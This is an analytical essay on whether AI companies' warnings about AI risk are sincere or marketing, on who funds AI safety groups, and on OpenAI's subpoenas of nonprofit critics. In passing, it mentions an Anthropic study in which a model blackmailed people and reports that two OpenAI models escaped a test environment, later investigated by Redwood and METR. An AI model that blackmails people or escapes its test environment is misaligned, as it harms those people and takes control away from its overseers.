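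A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This is the best evidence that Anthropic chose a frightening scenario partly for its effect. But the employee said the intended audience was policymakers, so the remark supports a charge of political persuasion better than one of salesmanship. The study would also be a strange advertisement, because it is unlikely to reassure a business that wants software to read its email.

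Altman soon made the same accusation as Sacks. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the handling of Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing", and compared Anthropic to someone who threatens to drop a bomb on people and then offers them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Not long afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access (Fast Company, *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*). Either OpenAI was using the marketing tactic Altman had just criticised, or it faced the same problem as Anthropic.

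### How fear might bring in money

In a letter of 27 March 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. But he objected to companies that spread alarm, and he distinguished between regulatory capture and a wish to promote "the power of their technology" as possible motives.

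In his newsletter The Batch on 8 May 2026, Andrew Ng argued that leading AI companies have a strong incentive to tell stories that make the technology sound powerful, the most extreme being human extinction. Business software often costs between $100 and $1,000 per user a year, but $10,000 starts to look reasonable if customers believe that an AI system can replace an employee who earns $100,000, or make that employee 50% more productive. Ng has an interest too, as his company sells AI courses and the same letter urges more people to learn AI.

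His arithmetic works much better for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction. An employer may well pay more for software that does an accountant's work, but the chance that the software will one day cause human extinction doesn't make it more valuable to the employer.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings from Amodei and others are part of a pitch to investors, "intentional or not". He jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely answer some emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars, and he says companies with such valuations need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful.

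Yet Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and he reports finding themes of empowerment and efficiency. If fear persuaded ordinary customers, advertisers would presumably pay to spread it. The argument that warnings are a sales technique is therefore stronger for investors and the press, the audiences that the technology critic Paris Marx emphasises. According to the subtitle of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors".

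There is little evidence that warnings about AI attract investors. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this, and thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the money and that the resulting rush to build AI had then made people worry. Uuk isn't neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their explanation is still the simpler one for the industry as a whole, although a particular company may have raised more money by describing its technology as dangerous.

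### What each explanation predicts

The public record should look different depending on whether companies believed their own warnings about AI or whether they made up or exaggerated the danger to sell it.

| Evidence | If fear is a sales technique | If the fear is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Alarming publications cluster around launches and fundraising | They appear when researchers find something, even at bad moments |
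| Withheld releases | Cheap, brief and well advertised | Sometimes expensive or unannounced |
| Resignations | Rare, because insiders know the danger is exaggerated | Some employees give up good jobs over it |
| People with nothing to sell | Few warn, or they repeat what companies tell them | Many warn for their own reasons |
| Age of the warnings | They start when there is a product to sell | They can be much older than the companies |

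Sacks has a point that warnings tend to coincide with launches. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a discussion of how the model might help people make bombs, and the warnings about GPT-2, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos also came out with those models. But an honest developer would publish warnings at much the same time, because people need safety results when they start using a model. California's SB 53 now requires a report with each new model. Companies also release models so often that almost any warning will fall close to a launch.

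Some warnings came at bad moments for the companies. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The escape exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a federal investigation. A sceptic could answer that it also made the technology look powerful, but few companies would accept those legal problems in return for publicity.

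Withholding Mythos probably cost Anthropic some sales, but perhaps fewer than it seems. Anthropic advertised its restraint with a video, and large customers got access anyway. Its annual revenue rate had also risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and according to the summary that lists Sacks's examples, the company could not add computing capacity fast enough. A company already short of capacity loses fewer sales by holding back a model.

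Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude is harder to explain as marketing. The company says it trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made its main rival, OpenAI, famous. The delay brought Anthropic hardly any publicity at the time and may have lost it a large lead, though only Anthropic knows whether the model was otherwise ready to sell.

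Several people have given up senior or well-paid jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned a year later amid disputes over how much priority safety should get, but he then founded an AI company, which makes him a less disinterested witness. Robert O'Callahan left a Google team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than O'Callahan's, said the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt".

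Resignations are good evidence about the people who resign, but less so about the executives who stay. Kevin Roose, a journalist who visited Anthropic in 2023, reported on people who had stayed. He wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there, and compared himself to a food writer at a restaurant whose kitchen staff would discuss only food poisoning, in a passage preserved on Willison's site. Employees may perform for a visiting reporter, but it would be difficult to keep that up across many conversations.

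Many people who warn about AI do not sell it. More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. They included Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, which made suspicion reasonable. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups also signed, and that they did not share the executives' interests. Professors don't get a share of OpenAI's revenue, though they can gain attention or grants from a frightening prediction.

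The central argument is also decades older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly and leave humans far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on how such a machine might threaten humanity, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. The companies' marketing departments therefore can't have invented the fear, although they could have used it to promote their products.

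Most of this evidence counts against the strong version of the charge, that companies invented a danger they don't believe in. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, that people who are sincerely afraid work for companies that benefit from their warnings.

### Whether companies silence their own staff

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, argues against both versions. On his Substack, he discusses interviews about extinction that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Most of the interviewees had already left their companies. Mowshowitz says that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that a company that wanted to profit from fear of extinction would let its most frightened employees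 talk.

This is a reasonable point against anyone who thinks AI companies want as much alarm as possible. But some current employees do speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly estimated a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, cites this estimate as an example of "criti-hype", criticism of a technology that exaggerates its power. The employees' letter of July 2026 is another exception, although it asked for slower development, and signing a collective statement is safer than speaking alone.

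Companies may discourage employees from speaking about AI risks because they fear lawsuits and bad press, but this would also fit the theory that the warnings are marketing. An executive can choose words and an occasion that suit the business, while a worried researcher may tell a journalist that the company should stop. A company that used fear to sell its products would probably want to control how much alarm it caused.

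### Sincere warnings that also sell

In a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei explained that he had previously concentrated on risks partly because companies that praise their own technology "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises him for presenting himself as an exception to AI hype before describing at length what AI could achieve. Amodei's explanation is candid, but it also fits the theory that warnings are marketing. The Straits Times column cites studies since the 1940s in which people were more persuasive when they admitted the weaknesses of their case. People may therefore trust a company's praise of its product more if the company also talks about the product's dangers.

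In June 2026, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* described executives softening their predictions of mass job losses. A month earlier, Fast Company had suggested that predicting doom was a losing brand strategy because AI had become so unpopular. Executives who had used job losses as a slogan would drop it once it repelled people. But executives who had sincerely expected those losses might also have changed their minds, since Ng could point to strong hiring of software engineers, the workers AI tools affect most.

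It is impossible to tell from the public record whether a chief executive fears AI and welcomes the attention, or fears it slightly less than he claims. In either case his company would publish alarming tests at launches, hold back some models and lose some worried employees. Internal documents might settle the question, for example if they showed Anthropic's managers discussing whether the blackmail study would help to sell Claude. In the only explanation of the study to come out of the company so far, the alignment researcher who spoke to Lewis-Kraus mentioned policymakers but not customers.

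## Who funds safety organisations and what they disclose

Critics who doubt the motives of nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research usually ask who funds them. In November 2025, while still the White House czar, David Sacks wrote on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own, and he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. Scribner reported that he was still using the phrase in September 2026. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who estimated the funding at more than $1 billion.

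Critics often call such money hidden, but they use the word for four different situations:

- Nobody outside the organisation knows who gave the money, because the law doesn't require it to say and it has chosen not to.
- The grant appears on a public website or in a tax filing, but few people who come across the recipient's work know about it.
- The money passes through an intermediary, and the public record names the intermediary instead of the original donor.
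- Someone who campaigns for a rule owns something that would become more valuable if the rule passed.

Most of the funding Sacks complained about is publicly disclosed but not widely known. Secret donors are less common, though one group that campaigns for AI safeguards has them.

### What the funding maps count

Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of organisations. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She names Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as "by far" the largest donor, and concludes that the movement was built from the top down. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The map includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language, but that doesn't prove anyone coordinates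 them.

The $1 billion total combines money that some groups have spent with money that another has received. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so the institute accounts for about half of the money. Most of its share was a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021, and an institute can hold such a gift for years.

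A good deal of the Open Philanthropy funding that Sacks called "propaganda money" paid for technical research. Roytburg notes that the organisation funded work on AI alignment (methods for making AI systems do what people intend), including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told her that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted the technology's benefits.

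The conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* reaches its total by adding $5.9 billion that donors connected with Anthropic have already given to $37.8 billion that they have promised. The promised amount matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what the company's seven co-founders would donate if they kept a pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. About 86% of the total has therefore not yet been given, and the pledge does not commit the founders to spending it on AI.

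Coefficient spends heavily, but mostly on causes other than AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it has given away $7 billion and is on course to give $2 billion in 2026, much of it for global health and farm animal welfare. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts its support for AI safety research at $336 million. The best available figure for its annual AI safety spending is an estimate of about $50 million in 2024, from EA Crux Project's unofficial compilation *Longtermist Funders*. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research alone in November 2025, so that estimate may be too low, or the budget may have risen fast.

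### Congressional fellows and RAND

The accusation predates Sacks's phrase. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

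The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes it as a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find government or think-tank placements for one or two years. Horizon says Congress needs such people because policymakers failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and might fail again with AI.

The critics in Politico's reporting feared that talk of distant dangers would distract Congress from rules to restrain technology companies now, which is almost the opposite of what Sacks fears. The AI researcher Deborah Raji was closer to Sacks, since she thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. The New American, a right-wing magazine, carried her objection and a reply from Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy. He said that Horizon was a separate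 organisation, and that its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government, so the arrangement was legal. Open Philanthropy's support for Horizon was not secret either. But a New Mexico constituent who called Heinrich's office about AI would probably not have known who was paying his adviser.

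In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for companies that build the largest models. RAND is a large research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND researches important topics and then shares its research. A spokesperson later told Fox News that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in writing the order. Both replies are compatible with Politico's account, because other people at RAND could have done the drafting.

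In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the story in a letter to Matheny. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 and that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The $16 million was already public, and Cruz's footnotes cite the grant pages on Open Philanthropy's website.

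The funders' grant pages give a fair amount of detail. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift that Matheny could spend at his discretion. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists how he used a later one, including for a research centre on China. The table shows some of the larger grants in the dispute. The RAND figures come from these two pages, and Horizon's come from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Georgetown's come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), and Redwood's come from Smith.

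| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 |
| RAND | $6 million | After July 2024 |
| RAND | $2.5 million | May 2025 |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | November 2025 |

The Stanford Review reports that Encode publicly names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. The Review also lists the Future Fund of the collapsed FTX exchange among Redwood's donors. It gives plenty of biographical detail about METR, such as that its founder has had an account on an effective altruism forum since 2014, but names no grants to the organisation. METR announced in 2024 that it had received money through the Audacious Project, a programme in which the conference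 organiser TED brings donors together to fund large projects.

### Money that passes through other hands

Horizon's tax records support a better version of the accusation than Politico's. Grantable lists about $30 million in gifts to Horizon, with 39% from Good Ventures and another 59% through organisations such as National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which mainly manage donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends a charity to receive the money. The tax filing then names the organisation that managed the fund, not the donor. People often use these funds for convenience, and some of this money may have been Moskovitz's too, but the filings don't show whether it was.

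Some journalism is funded through a similar chain. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters who work at other news organisations, including Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, calls this a "stenographer pipeline" because a significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Open Philanthropy. Readers can trace the funding, but they would have to find out that Tarbell pays the reporter and then look up who funds Tarbell.

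Financial details sometimes weaken the accusation. The Washington Examiner obtained documents about Ben Buchanan, an academic at the Georgetown centre whom Matheny recruited to the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of the centre's money, and Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in government. But the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers, rather than Moskovitz, paid for his work there. Critics can still object to his connections.

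### The unnamed donors to Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, has the most serious disclosure problem on the safety side. Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that none of the money be used to influence federal elections. The group also gave at least $5.5 million to three super PACs: the nonpartisan Public First, the Democratic Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican Defending Our Values. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that if the group honoured Anthropic's condition, the $5.5 million came from other donors, and the public does not know who they are.

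Six people gave directly to the three committees, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

Transformer asked the group who its other donors were, but the group declined to comment, as a matter of general policy. A spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said instead that it was speaking up for the public's wish for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Cohen, who had given money because the industry's political spending worried him, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

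Cohen is right that many American political groups do this. But Public First Action puts accountability and transparency at the top of its AI policy agenda, and when Transformer wrote, no other AI-related 501(c)(4) was passing money to super PACs. The main industry-side super PAC named its donors, although it also funded a separate group that didn't. Transformer accepts that transparency about AI models and about campaign money serve different purposes, but both let outsiders check what powerful people are doing.

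Anthropic's condition also achieves less than it appears to. If the company's $20 million covers salaries, polling and policy advertisements, the group can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs. Those donors are anonymous, so voters can't tell whether any of them own shares in Anthropic, though the group could publish their names.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 Sanjana Friedman argued in Pirate Wires, an online publication critical of AI regulation, that Dan Hendrycks might be helping to write a law that would send customers to his own company. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had helped to draft SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold tools for testing the safety of AI models and launched publicly that week. Friedman based the argument on the bill's requirement for yearly outside audits.

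Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor, would never become one, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Fortune (2024) reported that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a sympathetic account, values the shares at about $20 million, though any such figure for a new private company is a guess.

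Friedman had found a conflict of interest. Even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, a law that made developers prove their models were safe could have increased demand for its tools. Hendrycks could have avoided the conflict by making an arrangement before Gray Swan launched like the one he had at Elon Musk's company xAI. TIME had reported that he advised xAI for a salary of $1 a year and held no equity in it.

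Hendrycks kept supporting SB 1047 after giving up the shares, which he would have had little reason to do if they had been his motive. Friedman's article led him to resolve a conflict of interest, but it did not show that money was the source of his opinions, which he had been publishing for years.

### From a Facebook fortune to a report on Hugging Face

Coefficient, whose money has come mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, made its $36 million grant to Redwood in November 2025. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse what had happened, and the two organisations published their report on 26 August. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that AI safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

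Coefficient paid Redwood eight months before there was anything to investigate. The grant funded a staff who already knew how to study misbehaving AI agents and were available when OpenAI needed them. Given those dates, Stan (2026) goes too far in calling it "the grant that bought the investigation" in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

The Stanford Review adds that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient. A sceptic could reasonably expect her and her colleagues to take rogue AI seriously. But neither they nor their funder could have invented the central event, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had announced it in July. Bias is more likely in the interpretation, such as in how the investigators described the agents' motives. OpenAI also had some influence, because it chose its investigators and would presumably not want to invite back anyone who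 treated it unfairly.

### What would show that donors shaped the conclusions

Good evidence that a funder shaped a conclusion would be a contract giving it the right to approve a report, a message asking for a change, or a grant cut off after an unwelcome finding. Researchers can also look for bias statistically. In medicine, they have compared drug trials paid for by manufacturers with other trials of the same drugs. A similar comparison in AI safety research could be made by giving funded and unfunded experts identical test results and comparing their conclusions.

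The critics have mostly relied on weaker evidence. Cruz noted that Biden's executive order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. This is a good reason to think RAND influenced the order, or at least agreed with the people who wrote it, but it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. The official testified on 19 September 2023, and Open Philanthropy dates its $10.5 million gift to October. RAND could have known that the money was coming, and it received other money that year, but Cruz offered no evidence that a donor had suggested the recommendations.

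The Washington Examiner's case against Buchanan also does not show that Moskovitz's funding influenced policy. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Moskovitz had funded his centre and invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. But Anthropic did so in a 2025 letter, long after Buchanan joined the White House, and many people with no connection to Moskovitz also wanted to keep the chips out of China. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

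Coefficient's money probably matters most because it increases the number of full-time researchers worried about catastrophe, even if every person it funds is perfectly honest. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, used *lukeprog's quick takes* on a forum for effective altruists to invite people to start right-of-centre policy groups. He said that millions of dollars were available for proposals that looked promising as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who thinks those risks are imaginary would have little reason to apply.

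Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is real "isn't an argument against" it. He is right, but their funding affects how to count the experts who agree. If twenty organisations publish similar warnings and one donor chose all twenty, they provide much less independent confirmation than twenty organisations chosen independently would.

Donors may also have made the movement milder. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a contributor cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She claims that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. Elmore would like that funding herself, so she is not neutral. If she is right, some donors have steered money away from the most alarming message, which fits poorly with Sacks's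 description of a propaganda machine.

Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is also a small piece of evidence against the view that donors dictate what its journalists write. Transformer depends partly on Open Philanthropy's money through its publisher, the Tarbell Center, and Public First Action is on Open Philanthropy's side of the debate. One article can't prove that Tarbell's journalists are always independent.

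### Donors who own AI companies

Concentration is a better reason to worry about the funding than secrecy is. EA Crux Project estimates that Coefficient provides about 60% of the outside money for AI safety. A group that loses Coefficient's support may struggle to replace it, so its employees have a reason to avoid annoying Coefficient even if nobody there threatens them. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of what Coefficient distributed in 2025 came from donors other than her and her husband. That makes Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but it does not give the groups it funds another source of money.

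The funders also have old ties to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Moskovitz and Tallinn among Anthropic's early investors. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from them, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

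Donors may soon have much more to give. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion when the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Transformer had estimated the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each owned about 1.8% of the company and that it was worth well under half as much. At $965 billion, the same holdings would make the pledges worth about $97 billion, though the founders' percentages will have shrunk if Anthropic has issued new shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend nearly $40 billion annually, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations.

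Only part of this money would go to AI safety, but even a small part would exceed everything the field has received so far. Pirate Wires (2026) argues that the money is a danger to the public because employees who say they are frightened of their own technology will soon be rich enough to act on their fears. Stan is concerned instead that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on what those companies are worth.

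Stan's worry is more convincing than Sacks's accusation that the donors are paying for alarm. If METR found a dangerous flaw in one of Anthropic's models just before a donor planned to sell Anthropic shares and give the proceeds to safety research, publishing the finding could lower the share price and shrink next year's grants. This gives evaluators a reason to withhold such findings and go easy on Anthropic, and perhaps to be harder on OpenAI, whose problems might help Anthropic's shares.

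The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, supports researchers outside the big AI companies, and *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that it should keep doing so partly to "balance out AI company influence". Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He described its prospective donors from Anthropic as a collection of individuals and said that Coefficient did not have the personal stakes in the rivalry with OpenAI that other players had.

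Berger may be sincere, but his donors will still be shareholders unless they sell. They could remove much of the conflict by selling the shares before giving, or by paying large grants in advance, which they could not take back after a critical report. Evaluators could also publish how much of their income comes from people with stakes in the companies they test. Donors could still prefer researchers who share their fears, but these measures would let a researcher publish bad news about Anthropic without cutting her own budget.

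## OpenAI's subpoenas and the claim of secret coordination

OpenAI had been asking who funded its critics, and in the summer of 2025 it began using a court case to find out. It suspected that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind some of the nonprofits that opposed its plans. By 20 October, at least seven of them had disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them.

### What a subpoena can demand

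A third-party subpoena orders someone outside a lawsuit to hand over documents or give testimony. In US federal courts, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, the demand must be proportionate to what is at stake, and the lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient. In a dispute over an unpaid bill, for example, a company could subpoena a bank for records of the payment, but not for every email the bank wrote about its customer.

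Recipients who think a subpoena demands too much can object in writing, usually within 14 days. They then don't have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order it. They can also ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The First Amendment gives campaign groups some extra protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court used it to stop Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Recipients usually need a lawyer to use any of these protections.

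A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech because they fear legal trouble or expense. One cause is a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), which is filed to silence a critic. The critic could lose and owe damages, but California lets judges dismiss such suits early and make the plaintiff pay the critic's legal fees. OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofits but didn't sue them, so they risked no damages but also had no lawsuit to get dismissed. A subpoena can chill speech even if its sender only wants information, because the recipient still has to pay a lawyer and may have to reveal private conversations.

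### From Musk's lawsuit to Nathan Calvin's front door

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In August 2024 he sued in a federal court in California, claiming that the company had put business interests ahead of its founding agreement. He also wanted to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, but acknowledged that the public interest was at stake.

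Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. An amicus, or "friend of the court", gives the judge an opinion without becoming a party to the case. Twelve former OpenAI employees also asked in April 2025 to file a brief accusing the company of abandoning its mission (Fortune (2025)).

That same month OpenAI countersued. Musk had led a $97.4 billion offer for the company in February, and in its counterclaims OpenAI (2025) called this a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop his attacks. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face these claims, according to NDTV. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for people who had helped him.

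One evening that month, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and gave him two subpoenas, one addressed to him and one to Encode. On 19 August, a process server from Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm, knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Johnston was away, and his roommate texted him the news (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

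The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but Calvin waited to publish a full account until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, the transparency law Encode helped draft. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he said he had wanted the debate to be about the bill, not a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day that there was "quite a lot more to the story".

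NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. The names below come from Field's article. Encode is the only one known to have filed a brief in the case.

| Recipient | Connection to Musk's suit or to the restructuring |
|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments; joined two open letters about the restructuring |
| The Midas Project | Filed no brief; organised an open letter to OpenAI with more than 10,000 signatures |
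| Ekō, a campaign group | Filed no brief; campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Filed no brief; joined an open letter against the restructuring |
| Future of Life Institute | OpenAI asked other recipients about their contacts with it; its president, Max Tegmark, also received a personal subpoena |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit |
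| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Sponsored a California bill that could have stopped the restructuring |

### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published OpenAI's nine demands of Encode and Calvin, saying that people could judge for themselves what the demands were about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with Encode, transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*.

| Relevance to coordination with Musk | What OpenAI demanded |
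|---|---|
| Direct | Any part Musk played in founding Encode; any donations from him or his companies; any part he played in an open letter to OpenAI |
| Partial | Encode's coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI; its communications with any of them about the company; documents on the February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI |
| Much wider than Musk | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates |
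| Not limited to Musk | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure; everything on SB 53 |

The questions about Meta had some basis. Musk had asked Zuckerberg to help finance the takeover bid, according to a court filing described by Fortune (2025). The Future of Life Institute also had a link to Musk, who gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. But that gift was public and a decade old, and it isn't evidence of who funded Encode.

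The demand about SB 53 is much harder to justify. OpenAI asked for every document and message about the bill or its possible effect on the company, "including" any that involved Musk, so the demand also covered messages that had nothing to do with him. If Encode had complied, it would have handed over private conversations with legislators while they were still debating the bill. It would also have handed over private conversations with former OpenAI employees about a bill that protected whistleblowers at companies like OpenAI.

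OpenAI also wanted changes to SB 53. In a letter to Newsom's office, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin believed this could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law. Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on "harmonization with other standards". Even if Kwon's description is fair, OpenAI had a reason unrelated to Musk to want to learn its opponents' plans.

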